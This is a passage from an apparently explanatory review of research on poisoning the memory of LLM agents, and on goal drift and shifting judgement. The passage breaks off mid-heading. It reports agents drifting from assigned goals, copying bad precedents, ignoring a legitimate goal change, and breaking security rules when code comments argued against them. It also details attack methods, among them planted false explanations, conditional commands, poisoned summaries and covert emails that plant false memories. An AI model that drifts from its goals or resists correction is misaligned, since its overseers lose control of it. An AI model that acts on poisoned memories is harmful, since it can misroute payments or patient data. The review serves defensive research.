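The false note of Harlow Print's bank details costs the company money only if several things happen in turn. The assistant has to read the email, and it or its memory software has to store the new account number. Many memory systems rewrite what they store, so the number must come through still attached to the supplier's name. When an invoice arrives weeks later, the harness has to pick that note out of everything else in the store, and the model has to act on it. For an item that the agent has already read, the chance of harm in a later session is:

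P(harm) = P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(acted on | retrieved)

If an attack has three steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 51% of the time. An attack can fail often even when nearly every attempt gets something into memory. Published success rates need careful reading because in some experiments an attack counts as successful when it reaches memory, and in others when it changes a later action.

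### From direct access to ordinary queries

AgentPoison, an early attack that Zhaorun Chen and colleagues published in 2024, assumes that the attacker can write directly to the agent's memory. Each planted record pairs a trigger phrase with a harmful output, and a later request containing the phrase retrieves the record. Dong, Xu and colleagues objected in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) that attackers seldom have that access and usually can't put a trigger into other people's requests. Their attack, MINJA, requires only that the attacker can use the agent.

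MINJA is an attack on agents that keep one memory for all users. The harness stores each request with the agent's reasoning, and when a new request comes in, it retrieves the most similar records as examples. Suppose an attacker wants a hospital's agent to answer questions about patient A with patient B's data. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a false explanation of why the agent should look under B. The agent follows the explanation, and the harness stores the exchange. The attacker then asks more questions, each with less of the explanation, and the agent keeps looking under B because it has its earlier answers as examples. The last records pair an ordinary-looking question about A with reasoning that leads to B's data. A doctor's question about A will closely resemble those questions, so the harness is likely to retrieve these records as examples.

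Dong and colleagues tested this on a hospital-records agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent. Their main tests used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI models that are now several generations old. For each pair of victim and target, they mixed 10 or 15 attack queries with 30 or 50 queries from ordinary users. On average, the agent produced the malicious reasoning for 98.2% of the attack queries, which they counted as successful insertion, and later for 76.8% of the victim's queries. The second figure ranged from 57.0% on MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, to 98.9% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o. Performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed, except in question answering, where it fell by 10 percentage points.

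The attack's success also depended on what else was in memory. As the number of innocent queries rose from 25 to 100, the success rate on MIMIC-III fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. It stayed above 80% in the shop and on eICU, a second hospital database. Dong and colleagues suggest that malicious records stand out less in a search on MIMIC-III because its questions are short and similar from one patient to the next.

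### Correct memories as competition

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on a hospital-records agent that already had some correct memories. They used one pair of patients, one question about a stay in intensive care, and 50 wordings of the false explanation. When the agent's memory was empty, the attack succeeded in 62% of cases on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and in 53% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta.

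They then gave the agent six records to start with: four general medical queries and two correctly answered questions about the victim. Success fell to 7% on GPT-4o-mini and to zero on Llama. Doubling the number of attack queries from two to four made no real difference, but retrieving more records did:

| Records retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
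| 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 10 | 38% | 27% |

This agent ranks its records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. A plain question about the victim is closer to other plain questions about the victim than to one with a false explanation attached, so the correct records rank first. On GPT-4o-mini, the malicious records reached the context in 26% of cases when the agent retrieved three records, and in every case when it retrieved ten. With six starting records and four attack queries, retrieving ten probably returned the entire memory, but most of the attacks still failed.

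The attack on Llama failed at a different step. Sunil and colleagues found that the model accepted nearly all of the poison, but when it retrieved three records, its answers never used the wrong patient. They think it followed the pattern of the correct examples in its context. They use the term "injection success" for both models, but for GPT-4o-mini they explain it as retrieval into the context, so their figures are not comparable with MINJA's insertion rate.

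Sunil and colleagues infer that a real hospital system, with perhaps millions of records, would be very hard to poison this way. Their results support a narrower claim, that correct records about a particular patient help protect that patient. A newly admitted patient has no such records and so would lack this protection.

The same study tested a defence that gives each candidate memory a trust score from 0 to 1, stores only those that score well, and lowers the score as a record ages. Sunil and colleagues ran 101 malicious queries against it twice, each time with one model acting as both agent and guard. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidates that reached it, including legitimate ones, which kept malicious records out but left the memory empty. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, a Google model, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, all with perfect scores, and 54 of the 82 were malicious.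 A second filter at retrieval would have removed none of them. The scoring even included a comparison with the dataset's correct answers, which a working hospital agent would not have.

### Memory systems that rewrite what they store

AgentPoison and MINJA both assume that memory keeps text roughly as it arrives. In many current systems, a language model instead picks out the facts worth keeping and rewords them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tried both attacks, and a new one of their own, on three such systems. Each memory held 2,000 innocent entries, and the attacker tried to add one more. For a personal assistant, the attacker's answer came back in this share of the requests that contained the trigger:

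| Attack | Text stored as it arrives | A-Mem | LangMem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, adapted to work through conversation | 72% | 31% | 2% | 2% |
| MINJA | 45% | 26% | 3% | 3% |
| MemPoison | 99% | 89% | 83% | 95% |

Rewriting disrupted AgentPoison in three ways. The memory system dropped the trigger as noise, stored the trigger and the harmful claim as separate facts, or reworded the trigger so that later requests no longer matched it. Rewriting also broke up MINJA's chains of reasoning. The comparison puts MINJA at a disadvantage because it normally plants many records. It did poorly here even without rewriting. Wang and colleagues designed their own attack to survive rewriting by combining the trigger and the claim in one statement and making the trigger resemble a name, which summarising models tend to leave unchanged.

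The high rates apply only to requests that contain the trigger, so the rate over all of a user's requests would be lower. Someone has to get the trigger into a request, for instance by placing it in a document that the user later asks the agent to read.

A large memory gave little protection against this attack. With 7,000 clean entries and one poisoned one, the poisoned entry still ranked first in the search for over 95% of triggered requests. In the hospital experiment, the correct records resembled the victim's question more closely than the poisoned ones did, but here the trigger makes the request resemble the poisoned entry. Retrieving more records helps the attacker if the poisoned entries rank low, because a wider search is more likely to include them. If they already rank high, the wider search mostly adds clean records, which dilute the poison. Wang and colleagues saw this dilution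 with weaker attacks, but with five poisoned entries in memory their own attack succeeded every time, however many records the agent retrieved.

Their results also suggest that a model may be better at refusing to store a harmful claim than at rejecting one already in memory. When separate software wrote the memories and Claude Opus 4.6 only answered from them, the attack succeeded in 88% of cases. In Hermes, an open-source agent in which the model also decides what to store, it succeeded in 12%, mainly because the poison got into memory only 20% of the time. The attack on Hermes succeeded more often with other models, in 71% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 96% with GPT-4o. The two set-ups also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

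### Content the agent merely reads

In several experiments from 2026, the attacker never talks to the agent and can only publish or send something that it will read. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, built a benchmark of 3,240 such cases, called MPBench. They distinguish four channels through which an agent comes to write to its memory:

- Explicit instruction: a text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent stores it.
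- Standing policy: the system prompt tells the agent to keep whatever seems useful, and the model decides what qualifies.
- Compaction: the harness has a long history shortened, and the summary goes into memory.
- Experience to procedure: the agent turns a task it has finished into a reusable set of steps, known as a skill.

Nine weaknesses make these channels exploitable. Two are in the model, which can't reliably separate instructions from data or track where each passage came from. Two are in the prompts, which often give vague rules about what to remember and ask for summaries without regard to sources.

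The other five weaknesses are in the surrounding software. The harness stores memory entries without any check, and material from every source shares one context. Outsiders can send long texts to influence when compaction happens. New skills aren't checked either, and agents that refine their own skills treat each error-free run as confirmation that the skill works, so a harmful step can become more entrenched each time the agent uses the skill.

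Dash and colleagues defined six classes of attack and ran them on Hermes and on the personal agent OpenClaw, both with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Their "attack success rate" is the share of cases in which the malicious content reached memory. They report separately how often a stored item changed the agent's behaviour in a later session, and multiplying the two gives the overall rates here:

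| Attack class | What the attacker supplies | OpenClaw: stored / overall | Hermes: stored / overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | An order to remember something | 18% / 8% | 43% / 37% |
| Conditional command insertion | An order that takes effect when the user gives some common reply | 68% / 9% | 76% / 70% |
| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | A claim repeated so that a summary will keep it | 45% / 5% | 85% / 59% |
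| Policy-conformant fact injection | A false fact of the kind the agent keeps | 8% / 0.5% | 65% / 27% |
| False precedent insertion | An invented record of a past success | 32% / 4% | 73% / 26% |
| Skill-procedure insertion | A task whose harmful step ends up in a skill | Does not apply | 58% / 36% |

Whether a stored conditional command affects later behaviour depends heavily on retrieval. Hermes and OpenClaw stored these commands about equally often, but a stored command affected later behaviour in 93% of cases on Hermes and 14% on OpenClaw. Hermes puts its stored notes into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw consults its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Hermes also writes to memory more freely. Loading notes automatically and writing them freely help an agent with long jobs, but they also make the agent easier to poison.

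Dash and colleagues also tested four existing prompt-injection defences against these attacks. The best of them, PromptArmor, caught 68% of the malicious inputs and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. It caught 84% of attacks with a visible sign, such as an order to remember something, but only 43% of those that read like ordinary facts or records. Adapting the defences to memory poisoning helped little. The detection rate of PIGuard, a small classifier, rose from 38% to 48%, while PromptArmor's fell to 62%. Dash and colleagues therefore recommend checking what the agent writes to memory and recording where each entry came from.

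### Poisoned summaries

When an agent compacts its context, the harmful entry is the summary it writes itself. The invoice assistant's task record, "eleven invoices left to pay", lost the approval rule by accident, and an attacker can try to get a claim added during the same summarising step. Repeating the claim across several documents helps the attacker, because the summarising model treats recurring claims as important. The summary may also leave out where the claim came from.

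MPBench's rates for this class of attack cover only the effect of the agent's saved summaries on a separate, later session. Harnesses also shorten the current conversation in the middle of a task, and the same loss of sources seems likely there.

Repeated summarising does not reliably remove poison from an agent's memory. Wang and colleagues poisoned an agent's memory and then ran up to 40 rounds of harmless conversation while the memory system merged and condensed its entries. The attack's success rate fell from 96% after 10 rounds to 92% after 40. Over the same period, accuracy on ordinary questions fell more, from 93% to 81%.

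### Keeping the user unaware

A user who sees the assistant announce "I've noted Harlow Print's new bank details" can object. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, therefore counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, said nothing revealing to the user, and acted on the memory in a later session. The attacker sends one email and gets no feedback. The agent collects that email from a real mail server along with innocent messages. Personal agents can also check an inbox on a schedule while the user is away, so there may be no visible reply.

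Zhang and colleagues trained a model to write the emails by having it practise on a stand-in for the target. Across 56 test cases, the attack succeeded in 49 (87.5%) on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 40 (71.4%) on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and Sonnet 4.6. MPBench's overall rates on OpenClaw were all 10% or lower. The trained attack, the different model and the choice of cases probably each account for part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues planted each of 200 false memories directly in OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and kept the 108 that changed its behaviour, so the 87.5% is a success rate for memories already known to work on that agent and model.

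### One insertion across many sessions

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) follows a single insertion through a series of later tasks. The benchmark has 155 runs, called trajectories, each with 3 to 60 task sessions in office work, travel, banking or Slack messaging. Ninety-three trajectories stay within one kind of work, and 31 mix all four. The other 31 repeat the mixed sequences after about 48 harmless conversations have filled the memory.

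The attacker only adds one passage to one tool result, normally in the first session. The passage is meant to make the agent do something recognisable, such as send $10 to a particular account or recommend a particular hotel. In later sessions, the passage can influence the agent only through its memory.

Yang and colleagues compared five memory systems. A-Mem stores linked notes, Graphiti stores a graph of entities and relations, and Mem0 stores a list of extracted facts. Memora links its extracted facts to the full episodes they came from. Letta has searchable archives and a small core memory that is always in the context.

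They measured the effect on later behaviour in two ways:

- Reach by run = runs with at least one affected later session ÷ all runs
- Reach by session = affected later sessions ÷ all later sessions

Suppose ten runs each have four sessions after the insertion, and the agent carries out the attacker's aim in six of those 40 sessions, spread over three runs. Reach is 3/10 = 30% by run and 6/40 = 15% by session. The first is the chance that the poison ever has an effect in a run, and the second is how often it does across sessions. Neither includes the session in which the agent read the poison.

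The main comparison used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, on runs within one kind of work. Yang and colleagues tested a plain passage first. Then a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, revised the wording for each memory system, using a description of that system and feedback from practice runs in a separate environment. Each cell gives the result for the plain passage and then for the revised one, in per cent:

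| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later sessions | Acted on when retrieved | Reach by session | Reach by run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 98.9 → 97.9 | 89.8 → 93.4 | 23.4 → 47.1 | 21.0 → 44.0 | 45.7 → 71.0 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 → 100 | 33.4 → 30.6 | 23.2 → 30.4 | 7.8 → 9.3 | 24.7 → 30.1 |
| Letta | 98.9 → 95.7 | 64.9 → 72.2 | 23.6 → 64.1 | 15.3 → 46.3 | 16.7 → 50.5 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 → 77.4 | 56.7 → 71.7 | 13.9 → 29.3 | 7.9 → 21.0 | 14.5 → 39.8 |
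| Memora | 97.9 → 98.9 | 86.2 → 92.8 | 23.7 → 32.1 | 20.4 → 29.8 | 38.7 → 66.7 |

In every row, reach by session is the retrieval rate multiplied by the rate at which the agent acts on what it retrieves. For Letta with the revised passage, this is 0.722 × 0.641 = 0.463. The table therefore shows at which step each attack fell short. Graphiti stored the poison nearly every time but retrieved it in only a third of later sessions, because it keeps whole episodes and returns only short facts drawn from them. In one banking run, the store held the poison word for word, but the retrieved facts omitted it. In Memora, by contrast, a harmless fact can bring back the poisoned episode linked to it.

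The revised wording worked mainly by making the agent more likely to act on the poison. For A-Mem, storage and retrieval barely changed, but the agent acted on the poison twice as often. With the revised passage, A-Mem and Letta had similar reach by session, but the poison affected 71% of runs in A-Mem and 51% in Letta. Once it affected a Letta run, it affected most of the rest of that run.

Poison can stay in memory in two ways. In persistence, the harness retrieves the original poisoned entry. In propagation, it retrieves a later entry that also carries the poison. Such an entry can arise when the agent acts on the poison and the memory system stores a record of that session, so the harmful action looks like a precedent. In A-Mem, 40% of the sessions that retrieved the plain poison retrieved a later entry, with or without the original. The share was 63% for the revised passage. Someone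 cleaning the memory would therefore have to find and delete every later entry derived from the original, as well as the original itself.

The effects were weaker once the work became more varied. In the mixed runs, reach by session ranged from 2.7% to 14.3%, because the agent often retrieved the poison during unrelated tasks and seldom acted on it there. The innocent conversations beforehand reduced it further:

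| Memory system | Mixed runs: by session / by run | With earlier conversations: by session / by run |
|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 8.2% / 46.8% | 4.7% / 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 2.7% / 25.0% | 1.5% / 12.9% |
| Letta | 14.3% / 37.9% | 0% / 0% |
| Mem0 | 6.4% / 32.3% | 2.6% / 21.8% |
| Memora | 8.4% / 60.5% | 5.3% / 45.2% |

Letta's reach by session fell from the highest of the five to zero. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories affect what Letta promotes to its core memory, so later ones rarely get in. An earlier result fits this explanation. When they inserted the revised passage halfway through the single-domain runs instead of at the start, Letta's reach by session fell from 46.3% to 6.7%, while Mem0's rose slightly, from 21.0% to 25.0%. Letta would therefore look like the most dangerous of the five in tests that always start with an empty memory, but the safest in tests that fill it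 first.

Memora's last entry shows why both the per-session and per-run rates matter. About one in twenty later sessions went wrong, but 45% of runs had at least one such session. The per-session rate may be more useful for harmful hotel recommendations, but the per-run rate matters more for fraudulent payments, because a single one can do serious harm.

How often an agent acts on poisoned memories depends on the model as well as the memory system. Yang and colleagues tried the passages written for Luna on three other models. One of them, GLM-5.3-Flash, retrieved the poison from Letta in every later session but acted on it in only 15% of them, compared with 64% for Luna. Graphiti had the lowest reach with all four models. The memory systems also retrieve different amounts of text, so this comparison of complete products doesn't isolate the effect of how each one organises its memories.

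### Delayed effects

In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher describes a University of Calgary study of 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. The study covered chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Some attacks looked like normal behaviour for much of the interaction. Slow drift and backdoors in particular could pass a test that examined each step separately, because their effects appeared only in later interactions.

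MemoryDojo measured a similar risk. For Mem0, the revised passage made the agent carry out the attacker's aim 9.7% of the time in the session where it first read the poison, compared with 21.0% for the plain passage. In later sessions the revised passage worked far more often, with reach by session rising from 7.9% to 21.0%. Testing only the first session would therefore have made the revised attack look weaker.

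The delay can also be long. In the mixed runs, Letta's reach by session was still around 15% when more than 30 sessions had passed since the insertion, while the other four systems' reach declined over time.

### Simulated users, short histories and model judges

These experiments use scripted requests instead of real users, and the experimenters usually choose requests that give the poison a chance to work. In MPBench, the later request concerns the same subject as the poisoned memory. Zhang and colleagues wrote a specific question to test each false memory, and Wang and colleagues put the trigger in the request. The resulting rates therefore apply only when a relevant request comes along, and none of these studies measured how often that happens in someone's ordinary work. The tasks in MemoryDojo are closer to ordinary work, because Yang and colleagues drew them from an existing test suite.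 But a real user might also notice an odd payment on a bank statement and tell the agent to forget the account number, and scripted requests don't include that kind of reaction.

The histories are also short or artificial. Sunil and colleagues started with six memories, and the longest runs in MemoryDojo have 60 task sessions after a few dozen conversations. Wang and colleagues used thousands of entries but loaded them before the attack began. An assistant that has worked in an accounts department for two years will have memories that are out of date, contradict one another or repeat the same fact in several forms. These could crowd out the poisoned memories, as the earlier conversations did in Letta, or there could be fewer reliable records to compete with the poison.

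Many of the measurements depend on a language model's judgement. Ordinary software can check for the tool call that makes a payment, but deciding whether a rewritten note still contains the attacker's instruction requires interpretation. Dash and colleagues checked a sample of their judge's decisions by hand and found that they agreed with human ones. In MemoryDojo, GPT-5.6 Luna was the judge, even in the runs where it was also the agent, and a passage counted as stored or retrieved if only a fragment of it was present. If some of those fragments were harmless, the tables overstate how often the memory systems retrieve working poison and understate how readily the agent acts on it. Reach by session, the product of the two, would be unaffected.

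## Experiments on drift and biased judgement

The invoice assistant stopped checking for approval even though nobody had planted a false memory or sent it a hostile email. Researchers have tried to reproduce this kind of failure by putting agents under pressure for dozens of steps and measuring how far their actions drift from the goal in the system prompt. Others have tested whether reading and argument change a model's views, and whether persuasive writing changes its verdicts.

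### A simulated fund manager

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a portfolio at a fictional hedge fund. At each step, which represents one quarter, the agent receives a budget, a list of stocks with accurate growth forecasts, and tools for trading and looking up companies' carbon emissions. The system prompt sets one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions. The two goals call for different stocks, so the trades alone show which goal the agent is pursuing.

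The pressure on the agent comes from ordinary-looking messages, none of which contains a direct order to change its goal. News stories describe the fund struggling, investors and employees write to object to its strategy, and colleagues ask distracting technical questions. Once the agent has started to drift, favourable press coverage rewards the drift.

Arike and colleagues scored each run against a baseline run without pressure. Suppose that in the baseline an agent puts 80% of its available money into stocks that serve its goal, but under pressure it puts in only 60%. Its drift score is then 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The maximum score is 1.

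When the system prompt only stated the goal, all four models drifted. Agents told to maximise profit ended with scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions ended with scores between 0.25 and 0.37. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored above 0.9 in the profit version. Drift fell sharply in every model when the prompt added that the stated goal was the agent's only goal and that it should completely ignore the other one. Some of the original drift may therefore have been a reasonable interpretation of vague instructions, since a human manager whose investors complained about pollution might also consider their wishes.

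In a harder condition, goal switching, the agent must first pursue the other goal for a while. For example, it must maximise profit until the fund reaches $5 billion in assets, then turn to cutting emissions. The agent has to check for itself when the fund has reached that target. This is close to goal drift as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it, where a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall goal. The same can happen in a team of agents, where an agent assigned to check answers may keep rejecting good ones.

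The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards. GPT-4o-mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still kept almost entirely to its goal after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Agents were more likely to keep old stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones.

Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the system prompt was not the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of replaced replies. This suggests that models copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. The evidence is weak because most of the correlations with the original drift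 scores were not statistically significant. Arike and colleagues also considered the simulation too simple for comparing future models.

### Newer models and inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the simulation with more recent models and a simpler score, which describes the portfolio at one moment:

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned budget − misaligned budget) / total budget

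If an agent has $100, with $70 in stocks that serve its goal and $30 in stocks that don't, GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (70 − 30)/100 = 0.3. When all the money is invested, the score equals the misaligned share. Uninvested cash counts half, so $70 in aligned stocks and $30 in cash gives 0.15. The earlier score accumulated over the whole run, but this one returns to zero if the agent corrects its portfolio.

Every model except GPT-4o-mini kept to its profit goal, with only minor fluctuations, under 30 steps of pressure to cut emissions. The models that kept to the goal were GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B (an open-weight model from Alibaba), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Menon and colleagues tested Gemini and Claude both with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering.

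The newer models then took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, with the same system prompt and continued pressure. Over the next ten steps, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning adopted the drift and generally increased it. With reasoning, Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

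This matters for any company that changes the model inside an agent or passes work from a cheaper agent to a better one. A test that starts the new model with a clean context would miss the problem. However, every takeover in this experiment continued from the same GPT-4o-mini run, so some of the effect may be specific to that run.

Inherited drift was worse after goal switching. In one version, GPT-4o-mini spent 32 steps on the temporary goal and another ten after it should have switched back, before a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others recognised that the goal was now profit and put new money into profitable stocks, but did not sell the old holdings. In one transcript, Qwen3-235B called two holdings a drag on returns, then kept them because nobody had explicitly told it to sell.

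Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt told the agent to use its entire budget, including money already invested. When they left that requirement out, GPT-5-mini no longer kept perfectly to its goal after a takeover, while the other models changed little. So for at least one model, an unclear instruction could produce the same score as a lost goal.

They ran these experiments between December 2025 and February 2026. There seems to be no published replication on models released since.

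### Changing the goal on purpose

Copying past behaviour can also stop an agent from accepting a legitimate new instruction. In the goal-reversal test, a model maximised profit for 15 steps. The researchers then changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising emissions, without announcing the change, and ran ten more steps. They counted the new goal as adopted if average drift from the old one exceeded 0.8.

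The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept maximising profit. Claude with reasoning usually switched, and in one run it noticed that its earlier trades contradicted its instructions and decided to sell all its high-emission stocks.

Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over users' messages, so Menon and colleagues also tested whether this explains resistance to drift. They put a profit goal in the system prompt, followed it with a user message asking for low emissions, and applied no other pressure. The results did not line up well with the other tests:

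| Model | 30 steps of pressure | Takeover of the drifted run | Goal reversal | System prompt against user message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Kept its goal | Returned to the goal | Switched | Always followed the system prompt |
| GPT-5-mini | Kept its goal | Returned to the goal | Switched | Always followed the system prompt |
| Qwen3-235B | Kept its goal | Adopted the drift | Did not switch | Next best after the GPT models |
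| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kept its goal | Adopted the drift | Switched | Mostly followed the user |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Kept its goal | Recovered in part | Switched | Mostly followed the user |

A model can therefore rank its instructions in the intended order and still follow a bad precedent in its context. The last column is also hard to interpret as a measure of integrity, because the user is a principal too. Claude without reasoning usually obeyed the user, and in one transcript it took the message to mean that its goal had changed. In many products, that would be the right response.

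Menon and colleagues point out that preventing drift could itself be dangerous. At present, an agent with a harmful goal might drift away from it during a long task. An agent that never drifted would not have this limitation, and it might also lack corrigibility, the readiness to accept correction discussed earlier. They raise this point in their introduction but did not test it.

Their results show no such trade-off so far. GPT-5.1 resisted pressure and also accepted the reversed goal, while Qwen3-235B inherited drift and missed the reversal. Following the current system prompt instead of past behaviour would help an agent both resist drift and accept a reversal. But the reversal test gave the agents no warning of the change and no way to prevent it, so it can't show what an agent would do in the case that worries theorists, where it foresees a correction and has reason to resist.

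### A hospital queue and a code repository

Menon and colleagues built a simulated emergency room to see whether the trading results held in another setting. The agent's assigned goal is to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, whatever their condition. Critically ill patients have a 20% chance of dying at each step, and the agent receives reports of deaths, complaints and threats of bad publicity. Drift is the number of pairs of patients in the wrong order, divided by the largest possible number of such pairs.

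Most of the newer models kept to the assigned goal here too, though less steadily than in the trading simulation. Inherited drift was much weaker, and only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over from GPT-4o-mini under pressure. Menon and colleagues think the main reason is that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Shorter histories or the models' own preferences could also explain it.

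A high score in this setting means the agent is treating the sickest patients first. The hospital's owners could fairly say the agent has abandoned its goal, but many people would prefer the result. Drift scores measure obedience to an assigned goal, so how well they measure safety depends on what that goal is.

The same six researchers studied this kind of conflict in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026). They gave a coding agent a standing rule and 12 programming tasks. The rule favoured security or privacy in some runs, and speed or convenience at their expense in others, for example by requiring passwords in the source code. The code contained comments arguing against whichever rule applied.

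Agents broke rules that opposed security or privacy much more readily than rules that protected them. GPT-5-mini, which had kept its goal in the trading simulation, broke a rule favouring efficiency over security in every run by the ninth task. It also went from no violations to nearly constant ones when comments urged it to protect users' privacy. Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model from xAI, showed the opposite tendency and dropped a privacy rule when comments stressed the usefulness of full data. While designing their emails, Arike and colleagues had similarly noticed that appeals to helpfulness or avoiding harm worked better than blunt demands for a change.

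An attacker who can add comments to a company's code could exploit this by inventing a security concern. But some of the stronger comments are orders, so not all of this evidence concerns drift without commands. One comment, presented as a security review, forbids putting passwords in the file. A careful programmer who found it might well stop and ask which instruction was current. The test recorded only whether the agent followed or broke its rule, and left out tasks that the agent refused.

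### Views that change with reading and argument

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their views, gave them something to do, and then asked the same questions again. In some tests, two models debated or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. These concerned moral dilemmas and whether to answer unsafe requests. In others, a model read up to 80,000 words of political writing or researched a political topic for itself. The researchers also gave each model tasks in which its choice of tool implied a position. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the stated view changed, followed by the percentage in which the action did:

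| Model | Debate | Persuasion with information | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |

Stated views and actions did not always change together. After persuasion, GPT-5 changed its stated view far more often than its choice of tool, while Claude did the reverse. In longer conversations, stated views changed mostly in the early rounds, but actions kept changing later. A company that checked an agent only by asking for its opinions could miss some changes in its behaviour.

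The main text reports no comparison with neutral reading or conversation, so it is unclear how many of these answers would have changed anyway. The direction of the changes is weak evidence that the reading had an effect. Geng and colleagues found that views consistently moved towards the politics of whatever the model had read. Because the models started out mostly progressive, random changes could look like a move towards conservatism, but they would not explain the consistent moves in the progressive direction after progressive texts.

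To find out what in the texts caused the change, Geng and colleagues hid the sentences most relevant to each survey question. Grok 4 changed its view in 90% of cases after reading three conservative texts in full, and in 83–90% of cases with those sentences hidden. They infer that the general framing matters more than particular facts. However, Grok 4 also changed its view in 77–90% of cases after reading only the relevant sentences, so the test does not distinguish between the two explanations for this model.

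### When an agent ought to change its mind

Changing an answer after reading something is often the right thing to do. Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much. Let H be the claim that Harlow Print is the better of two printers, and let "text" be a favourable review:

odds of H after reading = odds of H before × P(text | H) / P(text | not H)

Suppose the assistant starts at even odds, and an independent customer would write such a review 80% of the time if Harlow were better and 40% of the time if it were not. The review is twice as likely if Harlow is better, so the odds become 2 to 1 in Harlow's favour. But if Harlow would have posted the review either way, it is equally likely in both cases and the odds should stay even. An agent that still moves towards Harlow gives the review more weight than the evidence justifies.

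An experimenter can make the ratio 1 by choosing the slant independently of the thing being judged, for example by tossing a coin. Any consistent change in the agent's judgements then makes them less accurate. But the agent does not know about the coin toss, and outside the laboratory the same wording might be informative. The formal condition for judgement integrity runs into this difficulty because it leaves open whether a "correct reasoner" knows the facts or only the evidence. Telling the agent how the text was chosen would remove most of the ambiguity. An experimenter cannot set the ratio this way for Geng and colleagues' political questions, because nobody can specify how far a good argument about gun control ought to move a reader.

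*Persuasion Propagation* (Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by making the persuasion irrelevant to the task. An agent might hear an argument about climate engineering and then research ways to quit smoking. A second group of agents had a neutral conversation of the same form, and a third had no earlier conversation. Most of the tests used gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model.

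After persuasion, web research took 56% longer than after neutral conversation, and the agent visited 16% more sites. The third group makes these figures much less striking:

| Earlier conversation | Average time | Average number of sites |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83 seconds | 2.5 |
| Neutral | 61 seconds | 2.1 |
| Persuasive | 96 seconds | 2.4 |

Compared with no conversation, persuasion made the research only about 15% longer and did not increase the number of sites, so the neutral conversation seems to have had the more unusual effect. Web activity also rose whether or not the agent had accepted the argument, so a change of belief is unlikely to be the cause. In a separate test, Jeong and colleagues told the agent just before its task that it held a certain opinion. The agent then made fewer searches than after a neutral statement, the opposite of the effect of persuasion.

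Their results also show how often a small model can change its opinion without much reason. When they used no particular persuasive tactic, gpt-4.1-nano changed its opinion and kept the new one in 52% of trials, compared with 63–69% when they used one. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 87% of trials without a tactic, more than with any of the tactics. Without such a baseline, all these changes could be mistaken for the effect of persuasion.

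### Hidden commands and persuasive prose

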